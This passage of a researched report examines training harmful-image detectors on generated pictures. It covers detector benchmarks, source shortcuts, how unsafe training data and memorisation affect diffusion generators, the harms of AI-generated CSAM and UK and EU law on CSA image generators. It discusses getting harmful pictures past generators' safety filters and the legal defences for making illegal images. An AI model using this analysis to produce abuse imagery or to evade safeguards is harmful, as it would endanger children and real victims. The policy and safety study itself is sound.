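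The largest version of their detector scored 68.4% and 71.7% on two outside sets of images, while the detector from Piao and colleagues scored 64.2% and 57.7%. So a detector trained partly on generated pictures can beat one trained mainly on real ones, and the ranking depends on the test. Other detectors did slightly better on each set, including one tested on its own developers' data.

Wang and colleagues also trained on different fractions of their data. Scores rose as they added data, but the second half added less than the first. These experiments varied the amount of data and the training method, not the source of the pictures, so, like Google's, they don't show what the generated pictures contributed. The researchers recorded where each picture came from, so they could find out by training once without the generated ones.

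### How real and generated pictures differ

Qu and colleagues tested eight detectors on both halves of UnsafeBench. The real pictures came from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, and the generated ones from an online gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. These are some of the F1 scores for sexual content:

| Detector | Main training pictures | F1 on real pictures | F1 on generated pictures |
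|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 78.3% | 67.8% |
| NudeNet | Real | 65.0% | 59.6% |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 67.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 86.6% | 82.7% |

NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded make the fairest comparison because both add a simple classifier to CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. NSFW_Detector was trained on real pictures and MultiHeaded on generated ones, and each did better on the kind it was trained on. A developer who trains a detector only on generated pictures should therefore expect worse results on real ones, and vice versa.

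The size of the gap is uncertain. LLaVA did far better on the generated pictures without any special training on them, so the two halves of the test may not be equally hard. The labels are also noisy, because the researchers agreed only moderately on what counted as unsafe (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The generated pictures were noisier and more complex than the real ones by standard image measures, and more of them were painterly or made up of several smaller pictures. Qu and colleagues gave 17 real unsafe photographs these styles and layouts, and the detectors generally recognised fewer of the altered versions than of the originals. This suggests that appearance alone causes part of the gap.

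Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on a mixture of real and generated pictures to make PerspectiveVision. It averaged 83.6% across five outside datasets, compared with 83.0% for GPT-4V. On the one dataset made up of generated pictures, it scored 67.5% and GPT-4V scored 57.7%. Qu and colleagues credit the generated training pictures for that lead. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a version on the real pictures alone.

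A detector trained on generated pictures may not work well on pictures from newer generators. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three detectors with human judgements of 400 generated pictures. The one called Unsafe Diffusion, apparently the same as MultiHeaded, matched the human judgements on 73.5% of the pictures, compared with 89.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's built-in filter.

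*No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four detectors, including ShieldGemma, on 1.5 million real web photographs. The detectors agreed much more closely than on generated pictures, but mainly about which photographs were harmless. Individually, they flagged 0.94%, 1.07%, 1.18% and 3.38% of the photographs, a total of 6.57%, and 6.1% of the photographs were flagged by at least one detector. These two figures are so close that more than nine in ten of the flagged photographs must have been flagged by only one detector. Close agreement on a set that is almost entirely harmless is therefore weak evidence of how well detectors recognise harm.

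### Pictures that are too easy

Generated pictures of injuries can look convincing and still do little to improve a detector. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for rescue robots that search for wounded people after a disaster. They had 362 photographs of manikins and of actors made up to look wounded. For each of five tasks, such as recognising severe bleeding, they enlarged the training data to 2,000 pictures per class with seven generation methods.

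No generation method consistently beat AugMix, which only distorts the real photographs randomly. Pictures from a large commercial generator gave the best result on severe bleeding, an average recall of 82.5% over the two classes. On torso injuries they gave 47.0%, slightly worse than always guessing the same class. With another type of detector, the same generator's pictures did 15 points worse than AugMix on bleeding. The photographs covered only 211 people, split between training and testing, so luck could explain much of this variation.

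The researchers then picked about 50 of the best pictures from each of several generation methods and used them to test detectors trained only on distorted real photographs. Recall was between 11% and 45% higher on the generated pictures than on comparable real ones. Many generated wounds were clean, well lit and shown from a good angle, while the real photographs had dirt, shadows and awkward viewpoints. Violence detectors could easily have the same problem, because a blurred phone video of an assault doesn't look much like a generator's typical picture of one.

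Small flaws in generated images may matter less when the classes are broad. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the flaws that hurt accuracy on aircraft had little effect on accuracy on ImageNet's broader classes until the flaws were fairly strong. Small flaws may therefore matter less for telling pornography from landscapes than for applying a policy to medical or artistic nudity, which depends on details.

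### Learning to recognise the generator

When most harmful training pictures are generated and most harmless ones are real, a detector can score well by recognising which pictures are generated. Suppose a developer has 1,000 real violent pictures and 9,000 real harmless ones, and adds 8,000 generated violent pictures to balance the classes. A detector that flags every generated picture and nothing else would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 89% and an F1 of 94% on the training data, but it would miss all violence in real photographs.

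Adding generated harmless pictures weakens this shortcut but can't remove it if the aim is to rebalance the classes. In the example, 10% of the real pictures are violent. To bring the whole set to 50%, more than half of the generated pictures must be violent, so a picture's source still partly predicts its class. The source would stop predicting the class only if 10% of the generated pictures were violent too, but then the whole set would still be 10% violent.

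Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved a related result for datasets in which the background also hints at the class. If most landbirds in a dataset appear over land and most waterbirds over water, a developer might generate landbirds over water to break the link. But a generated picture with water in it is then probably a landbird, and a real one a waterbird. They showed that in every such dataset, whatever the developer adds,

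P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

where Y is the class, B the background and G the source. In other words, the background and source together always reveal something about the class. This only matters if a detector can tell the sources apart, but detectors of generated images do that well.

Their remedy is to train the classifier first on a balanced set of generated pictures and then fine-tune it on real ones, so neither stage rewards it for recognising the source. On faces, dogs and birds, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 20% over earlier methods. The Fill-Up method for rare image classes also ends with training on real images alone. ShieldGemma 2 and SafeAtlas-VL appear to mix real and generated images in a single stage.

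A detector that associates generated pictures with harm should raise more false alarms on harmless generated pictures and miss more harmful real ones. ShieldGemma 2's published figures allow only a rough check. Its false positive rate for violence was about 10% on the internal test, which was fully generated, and 4% on UnsafeBench, which mixes real and generated pictures. This fits the prediction, but the rates for dangerous content, about 9% and 11%, do not. The harmless pictures in the two tests also differed in difficulty, so separate results for real and generated pictures would be much more informative.

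The proportion of generated pictures in the training data also matters. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier may learn to tell real scans from generated ones instead of learning the signs of a tumour, and that this risk grows with the share of generated scans. ShieldGemma 2's ratio of four real pictures to each generated one offers some protection, as long as enough of the real ones are harmful.

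### When the generator refuses

Companies that offer image generators try to block the pictures these detectors need for training. They may remove harmful pictures from the generator's training data, refuse or rewrite requests, steer the denoising process away from certain concepts, or screen the finished pictures. A developer who asks one of these services for violent pictures may get nothing or a mild version of the scene.

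Mild versions are a particular problem for developers who label pictures by what they requested. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 requested pictures come out violent, and the service's filter blocks 95% of those and none of the others. The developer receives 6,200 pictures, only 200 of them violent, so labelling every picture violent would make 97% of the labels wrong. The 200 are also unrepresentative of violent pictures, because they are the ones the filter missed. They could be valuable difficult cases, or so mild that people would disagree about them.

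Google had the advantage of owning its generator, Imagen. It doesn't explain in its paper how it set Imagen's safeguards, but 39% of the internal test pictures for the sexual policy broke that policy, so the safeguards didn't remove all such pictures. Smaller teams depend on what a supplier permits. Zhang and colleagues, who studied emergency medicine, chose their commercial generator partly because they could change its moderation setting. Safety filters can therefore influence which generator a project uses, even if another makes better training pictures.

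One way to avoid the conflict is to generate the harmless examples. Piao and colleagues used an image editor to turn real unsafe pictures into safe ones by changing only the offending part, such as replacing a weapon with a camera. Because the background and composition stay almost the same, a detector trained on these pairs learns what makes a picture unsafe. The training raised the detector's average score from 45.6% to 49.4% on a test built with the same editing method.

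That gain may be smaller than it looks. The average covers five policies, and more than half of the improvement came from a policy under which every picture is safe. Only the safe pictures went through the editor, so the detector could also use traces of editing as a clue that a picture is safe. The method adds no examples of new kinds of harm, so it should help precision more than recall. This may be a smaller drawback than it seems, since the borderline cases in ShieldGemma 2 also helped mainly with precision. But the method starts from real harmful pictures, so most developers couldn't use it for CSAM.

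Developers of text detectors face a similar conflict, because language models also refuse many requests for abusive writing. ToxiCraft starts from a few real examples and has a language model write varied new ones. GRAID first generates examples under geometric constraints, to spread them across the range of possible texts. Several language-model agents then criticise and revise the examples to add new styles and unusual cases. Both projects reported better detectors. Reviewers can usually check a sentence faster than a detailed picture, and with less distress. However, generated text can also have a recognisable style, which a detector may learn instead of the abuse.

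## How the generator becomes a source of harm

A generator that makes realistic pictures of violence or abuse can do harm even if nobody misuses it. The pictures may be harmful or illegal in themselves, staff have to look at some of them, and some may be copies of photographs of real victims. If the generator leaks, anyone who obtains it can make as many more pictures as they like. Generators of synthetic fraud data are less dangerous because an invented payment hurts nobody, but criminals who obtained one could use it to test what a bank's detector misses.

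### The pictures and the people who check them

Developers need many pictures to train a detector. Google generated about 30,000 for ShieldGemma 2, and many of them broke its policies. A violent or sexual picture is still harmful when it was made for a good purpose. Outsiders can steal the collection, an employee can copy it, and researchers may publish it so that others can reproduce their results. If the minority class is CSAM, the developer has produced a collection of CSAM.

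People also have to check the generated pictures, which exposes them to harmful content. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had eight people rate 1,500 generated pictures, 250 for each of five kinds of harm and 250 made from harmless news captions. Each picture received at least four ratings, so each person rated about 750 pictures on average. The raters put 47% of the gore pictures in the most extreme category. If they shared the work evenly, each saw nearly 60 of these.

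The results also show why a developer can't skip this step. Only 47.6% of the pictures requested as sexual had sexual content, so a developer who wanted 10,000 sexual pictures would have to generate about 21,000 and sort them. Of the pictures requested as self-harm, 34.5% showed self-harm and 71.9% showed violence, so someone checking for one kind of harm will often see another. Software can do most of the sorting, as Gemini did for Google. But the moderation tools that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested missed many harmful pictures, and a developer who relied on them alone would train the detector on harmful pictures labelled as harmless.

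### Leaked and reused weights

A thief who steals the generator, rather than a set of its pictures, can make any number of new ones, including scenes that its builder never requested. The generator keeps that ability even after the training data and the output are deleted. The sensitive part may also be a small file, because a LoRA adapter contains only the changes that specialise a larger model, which is often public.

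A generator can leak without an outside attacker if an employee keeps a copy or the company reuses it in a product with weaker controls. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) point out in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that no central authority can restrict a model that people have already downloaded. They also describe offenders who fine-tune models on pictures of particular children, and underground networks that distribute models built to make CSAM, which suggests that a stolen generator of this kind would find users quickly.

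### How unsafe training pictures change a generator

In *No Safe Dose*, published in May 2026, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues measured the effect of unsafe training data. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image model separately on seven datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. The LlavaGuard detector classified pictures as unsafe using nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons and hate. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to produce unsafe content.

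| Training pictures | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| About 8 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4% as the unsafe share rose from 0% to 9.6%, and most of the increase came before the share reached 5%. The increase appeared only with prompts meant to produce unsafe content. With harmless prompts, about 1% of every model's pictures were unsafe, so ordinary users would have noticed no difference.

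The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, unsafe output was 20.6% when they made up 1.2% of the collection and 26.2% when they made up 9.6%. But all the models trained for the same number of steps, so each picture in the smaller collection was used in training about eight times as often. To separate the effect of share from that of repetition, the researchers trained another model on 0.6% unsafe pictures for twice as long. The extra training raised its unsafe output only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share added 1.6 points. They ran this check only once.

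The exact percentages depend partly on the random seeds. The researchers retrained the 0% and 1.2% models with five seeds and generated pictures from each with five more. Unsafe output averaged 17.7% and 21.8% respectively, but single results for the 0% models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. In both published grids of 25 results, the first row is identical to the first column, so somebody may have entered four results twice in each grid. The main finding still holds, because the highest result at 0% (20.1%) is below the lowest at 1.2% (20.6%).

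Filtering didn't eliminate unsafe output. A stricter filter, which kept a picture only if four different detectors passed it, lowered unsafe output from 16.6% to 13.6%. A model trained on filtered real photographs, instead of the generated pictures in the main collections, did worse, at 23.1%. Unsafe output probably remained after filtering because a generator can combine harmless parts. A model that has learned from pictures of people, knives and red paint has most of what it needs to generate a picture of a stabbing. A text encoder trained to suppress unsafe concepts helped more than filtering, but still left unsafe output at 9.6%.

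Most of the prompts that produced the remaining unsafe pictures did so only some of the time. When the researchers ran 256 prompts 16 times each through a 0% model, 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and the rest sometimes did. A developer who tries a prompt once and gets a harmless picture has therefore learned little about whether that prompt can produce an unsafe one.

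Later training on safe pictures undid much of the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four detectors had rated safe. Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the 0% model and from 26.4% to 32.2% for the 9.6% model. This may be because fine-tuning makes pictures more realistic, so detectors recognise more of the unsafe ones.

A generator built for a minority class might train on 50% or 100% harmful pictures, far beyond the range of this experiment. It would very probably produce more harmful output, but the results can't show how much more. The researchers summarised them with a curve,

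unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

where p is the percentage of unsafe training pictures. At p = 100 the curve gives 27%, hardly more than at 9.6%. This can't be right for a generator trained only on violent pictures, which would have little else to produce. The curve describes collections that are at least 90% safe. The low rate under harmless prompts may not hold for a specialised generator either, and it might add violence to scenes where nobody requested any.

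The experiment also differs from what most detector developers would do, because the researchers trained models from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing one on harmful pictures, and they used no CSAM, which would have been illegal. Still, the results by category suggest that examples matter most for harms with a specific look. Pictures of weapons or drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in the original collection. Yet raising the unsafe share of the training pictures from 0% to 9.6% increased weapons or drugs in the output only from 2.9% to 3.7%, while nudity rose from 2.7% to 5.1%. Harmful training pictures may therefore improve a generator most on content that ordinary models draw badly, which is also the content for which developers are most likely to want a specialised generator.

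### Copies of real people

A diffusion model trained on few examples may reproduce them, because the training loss rewards exactly that. For any noisy record x_t, the prediction of the clean record with the lowest possible training loss is a weighted average of the training examples:

best prediction = Σ w_i x_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t x_i‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t)))

Here x_i is a training example, ᾱ_t again measures how much of the original record remains, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the training data contain only two frauds, with scaled amounts of 1.5 and −0.5. At step 207, where ᾱ is 0.64, a noisy amount of 0.6 gives them weights of 71% and 29%, so the best prediction is 0.92, which lies between the two. Later, when ᾱ is 0.99, a noisy amount of 1.3 gives practically all the weight to the first fraud, and the best prediction is 1.5. A generator that always made the best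 prediction would therefore reproduce one of the training frauds every time. Diffusion models produce new examples only because their networks don't make the best possible predictions.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted training images from diffusion models in 2023, and newer work shows when models copy their training data. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) compares networks trained on 1,000 and 50,000 small photographs. The network trained on 1,000 reproduced its training data, and the networks were most prone to memorisation at intermediate noise levels. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the share of generated images that were copies by the end of training ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100%.

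The same work follows two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces. Once memorisation began, the models' pictures became less alike, and each model's output moved closer to its own training set. This need not happen with enough data. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) describes earlier findings that models trained on separate large datasets become almost identical and generate new images.

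A training set of thousands of pictures can still be too small to prevent memorisation. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports a memorisation rate of 29.2% for a model trained on 10,000 faces. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows full memorisation with 128 faces and with 10,240, for both ordinary diffusion and flow matching.

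*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that, in theory, the training time needed for memorisation grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. This may explain why researchers don't see memorisation in ordinary training on large datasets. It also implies that memorisation begins after each example has come up a roughly fixed number of times. In the main experiments of *No Safe Dose*, each of the 8 million pictures came up about three times. The same amount of training on 394 card frauds would repeat each one about 65,000 times. A developer would stop much sooner, but even a hundredth of that training would repeat each fraud about 650 times.

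The model trained on 10,000 faces copied typical faces earlier in training than unusual ones, which is a little surprising because privacy researchers tend to worry most about isolated records. Stopping training early might therefore protect unusual victims or customers better than typical ones. However, this result only concerns how soon copies appear, and an attacker may be able to learn that an unusual record was in the training set without seeing a copy of it.

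A common test for memorised images can miss copies of rare examples. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) uses this test, which counts a generated image as memorised if it is much closer to the nearest training image than to the second nearest. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, both are equally close to a generated copy, and the test misses even a perfect one. Developers who have duplicated their rare examples can avoid this by removing the duplicates before running the test. The models in that paper hide parts of an image instead of adding noise, and those trained on small sets could rebuild training images with 95% of the content hidden.

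Most of these experiments used small pictures and networks trained from scratch, so they don't show how much an adapter or a fraud generator would copy. An adapter changes fewer parameters, which might limit copying. EmDT, the fraud generator trained on about 295 frauds, produced records only slightly closer to its training data than to unseen frauds, so a small training set doesn't always lead to wholesale copying.

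A payment record copied from the training data may expose a customer, and a copied photograph of an assault shows the victim to everyone who opens the file. Staff may also handle the photograph carelessly because they believe the person in it doesn't exist.

### When public models can already make it

Some developers may argue that one more generator adds little harm, since anyone can already download a model that makes violent or sexual pictures. Giakoumoglou and colleagues provide good evidence that such models are already available. They tested five open models on consumer hardware, without outside safety filters. The share of pictures that contained the requested harmful content was 89.2% for gore, 47.6% for sexual content, 46.0% for hate speech, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm.

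Earlier models were also permissive. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, sent violent and sexual requests to ten popular public models, and an automatic classifier rated only 35.5% of the resulting pictures safe. *No Safe Dose* includes a similar test of 17 open models released between 2022 and early 2026, and the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Better realism may explain some of that rise. So for ordinary violence, a generator on a company's locked server adds little to what is already available.

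But the argument covers only part of the harm:

added harm = harm inside the company + chance of a leak × extra harm after a leak

Because other models are already public, a leak of the generator adds less harm, but this doesn't reduce the harm to the staff who check the pictures or to the victims whose photographs the generator has memorised.

How much extra harm a leak would do depends on whether the specialised generator is better than public ones at producing harmful content. A community fine-tune tested by Giakoumoglou and colleagues produced sexual content for 50% of sexual requests, compared with 32% for its base model. A general-purpose model reached 66%. Each figure is based on only 50 pictures, and a gap as large as that between 50% and 32% would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Specialisation probably makes a generator better at producing such content, but a more capable general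 model can outperform a specialised one. Schneider and Hagendorff also found that models from a community site were less safe than those from a general model library, though the two groups differed in other ways.

Developers usually build a specialised generator because public models don't make suitable training pictures, so a leak would give criminals a capability they lacked. The marginal-risk argument therefore works best for a developer who runs an unmodified public model, because a thief would gain only the pictures.

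Small risks also add up. If fifty companies each build a generator with a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 64%, though each company could truthfully call its own risk small. A company is also responsible for what its generator produces, even if other people's models can produce the same content. This matters most for CSAM, because making the picture can itself wrong a child.

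### Why generated CSAM harms children

Much generated CSAM shows real children, though people sometimes defend it as harmless because nobody abused a child to make it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe offenders who alter innocent photographs from social media, make new images of known abuse survivors, and use faked images to blackmail children for money or real pictures. Some teenagers make such images of their classmates. In the first half of 2026, children sent 420 reports of suspected faked sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a British service that helps get such images taken down, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these fakes may not have come from AI.

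Images of invented children cause harm too. Police have to work out whether each realistic image shows a child who needs help, and time spent on an invented child delays the search for a real one. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, used to recognise many generated images by their overly polished look. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this no longer worked in 2025. Sellers also take custom orders for generated CSAM, which rewards people for building better tools to make it. Some widely used image models were trained on a web dataset that contained links to real CSAM, so even an image of an invented child may derive partly from images of real abuse.

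Ó Ciardha and colleagues also argue that generated CSAM can make abuse seem normal and draw people into offending. The evidence for this is weaker. In one survey they cite, people who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. This doesn't show that viewing caused the contact, because a stronger sexual interest in children could cause both. Some population studies have found fewer sexual offences where pornography, including CSAM, was easier to get, but these weren't controlled experiments either.

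Moen and Sterri argued in 2018, before modern image generators, that material involving no real child might not be inherently harmful and might prevent some abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that a drug programme can supervise each dose, whereas people can generate CSAM privately, in any amount and as violently as they like. They leave open whether some other, carefully controlled material could help certain people avoid offending. The case against generated CSAM doesn't depend on the answer, because the harm to recognisable children and to investigations is much clearer.

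*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. The IWF says that some of the images show children under two.

The number of videos grew even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, from January 2026, puts 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category and says they often showed real, recognisable victims.

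The comparison with 2025 may slightly exaggerate the long-term growth in images. The IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, it found about 7,000 images in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, so 2025 was a low year for images. Even so, 6,310 in six months is a faster rate than in either year. All these figures count what analysts found, which also depends on where they searched.

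A company that generated CSAM to train a detector would intend to keep the images internal, so it might avoid most of these harms if nothing leaked. But if its generator had trained on photographs of real children, it could produce images of a recognisable child from the start, and the company's own staff could see them even without a leak. If the images did leak, nothing in them would reliably show where they came from, and the police would have to treat each one as a possible photograph of a child in danger.

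## What the law allows when the rare class is illegal to make

A company that trained a CSAM detector on generated images would usually adapt a model to make the images and then make them, and the law treats these two acts separately. Making the images is a crime in the United Kingdom and the European Union, and usually in the United States, unless the company has a specific defence. None of the three has a clear exception for training a detector. The rules on the model are newer and harder to apply.

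### The British offence for image generators

The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 bans CSAM, including pseudo-photographs, which are images that look like photographs but may come from a computer. The government confirms in *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) that making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is therefore already illegal. The maximum sentence for making an image is ten years in prison.

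Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* partly because possessing a model specialised to make such images was not an offence. Section 72 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and the new section makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term means anything made or adapted for creating CSAM or helping to create it, including programs, electronic files and online services. A LoRA adapter trained for this purpose would almost certainly count, even though it can't produce a picture without the larger model. The offence also covers generators of some images that don't look like photographs, so a developer couldn't safely avoid it by generating cartoons.

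The maximum sentence is five years, and a sentence of at least 12 months also puts the offender on the sex offenders register. Company directors and managers who consent to the offence, or connive at it, are personally liable. The offence also applies to what UK nationals and UK companies do abroad, so a British company could not avoid it by renting servers in another country.

According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models to make CSAM. This should reassure a developer whose general-purpose model somebody else misuses. It is less reassuring for a company that builds detectors, because section 46A doesn't require a sexual or commercial motive. A company that fine-tunes a model to produce CSAM for a detector is still adapting it to produce CSAM, so it would need a defence even if its intentions were good.

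Section 72 did not take effect when the Act became law on 29 April 2026. Ministers choose the start date, and in late July the official text still gave no date. By 6 November ministers had made further regulations to start at least one other part of the Act, so the position may have changed since July. Until section 72 starts, a company that holds a specialised generator but no images doesn't commit the new offence. It could still be liable under the 1978 Act if the generator has memorised illegal photographs, because that Act also covers stored data that someone can convert into an indecent photograph. It is doubtful, though, whether a model's weights could count as such data.

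### Whether preventing crime is a defence

Suppose a British company adapts a public model, generates 5,000 CSAM images, stores them and sends them to another firm for labelling. Each step raises a different offence, and the defences differ too:

| Step | Law | Most relevant defence |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the model | Section 46A, once in force | The company did it to prevent or detect crime |
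| Generating the images | Protection of Children Act 1978 | It was necessary to prevent or detect crime |
| Storing the images | Criminal Justice Act 1988 | The company had a legitimate reason |
| Sending them for labelling | Protection of Children Act 1978 | The company had a legitimate reason |

The first defence looks promising for a company building a detector. It isn't limited to the police, and software that finds CSAM detects crime. The company would have to prove its purpose, and could try to do so with project plans, contracts and evidence that a platform wanted the detector. Ofcom's recommendation that some platforms look for unseen CSAM would also help.

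Generating the images is much harder to defend because the company must show that it was necessary, not merely useful. If the company could have trained a good enough detector on lawful material, the defence would probably fail. Even if no other method worked as well, a court might ask how much the detector improved, and the experiments on ordinary images suggest that the improvement could be small. The company also couldn't show that generated CSAM improves a detector without first making some.

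A "legitimate reason" for keeping the images may be almost as hard to show. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), which involved a university lecturer, the High Court contrasted people who use research as a pretence with genuine researchers who have no alternative to possessing such material. A company that had other ways to build its detector would struggle to show that it belonged with the genuine researchers.

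The government doubted that existing law protected companies that test AI models. Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce CSAM. The necessity defence for making images already existed when he wrote this. If that defence doesn't safely cover checking a model's safeguards, a company can hardly rely on it to generate thousands of images for training.

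Prosecutors might still decide not to charge a well-meaning company. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service for England and Wales, must consent to any prosecution under the 1978 Act. But that decision would come after the company had made the images, so it would give no protection in advance.

### What authorised testing covers

Section 111 of the Act lets ministers make regulations that create a defence for people they authorise to carry out "technology testing activities". Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime to break them, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence under it until ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester.

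In November 2025, the House of Lords heard that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images while checking a model (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The new defence was meant to let companies find weaknesses in their models and design out harmful outputs. It could protect authorised testers for making images as well as for holding a generator, because the Act lists both offences among those to which the defence can apply.

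However, the tester must be investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create illegal material, or checking whether the technology can be used to create it. Training a detector serves neither purpose. Even testing a finished detector on generated CSAM appears to fall outside the definition, because the detector recognises CSAM instead of creating it. The power therefore doesn't provide the shared test sets that the National Crime Agency suggested to Ofcom.

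The words "in connection with" could create a harder case, because the definition covers activities connected with testing as well as the tests themselves. Suppose an authorised tester tries 10,000 prompts on a company's model and gets 30 illegal images. The company might want to train its output filter on those 30 images before repeating the test, and it could argue that this was connected with the testing. The argument has some chance of succeeding, but the first test would already have shown that the model could make CSAM, and ministers could require the tester to delete the images. Generating another 5,000 images to enlarge the training set would be much harder to justify as testing.

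Parliament could have written a defence for detector builders but didn't. It may not have considered them, or it may have wanted to avoid permitting large collections of new CSAM. Testers can stop once they have shown what a model can do, but detector builders need many varied images for training and have a reason to keep them.

### Generators of sexual images of adults

Sexual images of adults raise different questions because many are legal. Section 99 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images of people. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), describes such generators as nudification tools. The maximum sentence is three years. Unlike section 46A, section 99 doesn't cover mere possession.

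A detector builder has a better defence here because, besides relying on the defence for preventing crime, it can prove that it took all reasonable steps to stop the generator from making images of people without their consent. For example, a company that wanted to detect faked nude pictures might use only photographs of adult volunteers who had agreed to this use, and block the generator from accepting any others. This option doesn't exist for CSAM, because a child cannot consent.

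Some pornography involving adults is illegal to possess, so people building detectors of violent pornography can face similar problems. The Act contains a new offence of possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation, although in the July text this too had no start date yet. Anyone with a legitimate reason to possess the image has a defence. Training a detector could plausibly qualify, and the builder wouldn't also have to answer a separate charge of making the image.

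### The European Union's ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added the ban as Article 5(1)(bb). INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international association of hotlines that take reports of CSAM, lists two situations in which the provider of a system breaks the rule:

- The provider specifically intends the system to generate or manipulate CSAM.
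- CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards against it.

The rules also prohibit anyone from intentionally using an AI system to make CSAM, whether or not the system was built for that purpose. Fines for breaking the AI Act's prohibitions can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

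A generator built to produce CSAM for training a detector seems to fall within the first situation, because the rule depends on the system's purpose, not on what happens to the images later. Keeping the generator inside the company would not necessarily help, because the AI Act treats a company that builds a system and uses it itself as a provider, just like one that sells it.

The second situation could affect developers who have no interest in CSAM. A company might switch off a model's safety filters and adapt it to make sexual images of adults for training an ordinary pornography detector. If the model can then easily produce sexual images of children, the company may be breaking the rule. Much would depend on the meaning of "reproducible". In the repeated tests in *No Safe Dose*, most of the prompts that could produce an unsafe image did so only some of the time, so a regulator would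 have to decide how often a prompt must produce such an image to count as reproducible.

INHOPE also describes a limited defence for people who do not act "without right". The defence depends on national law and can cover some criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. The same phrase appears in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to criminalise the production of CSAM. The directive's preamble allows countries to provide a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose, so a university in one country might have a defence that a company in another lacks. Training a detector does not necessarily count as a scientific purpose just because it involves research.

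The AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to most development work before a system is released or put into use. An academic group that studied generated CSAM and never used the resulting detector might try to rely on the first exclusion. A company that wanted to sell the detector would have a weaker case, because research would not be its only purpose. Both exclusions lift only the AI Act's own rules, so neither is a defence to a criminal charge for making the images.

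In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, also provisionally agreed to update the EU's 2011 criminal law directive. The new version would cover AI-generated CSAM and systems designed or adapted to produce it. As of early December it still needed formal adoption, and countries would then have to write it into their own laws. The update could make the law clearer for detector builders, but it could also leave them with 27 slightly different national versions.

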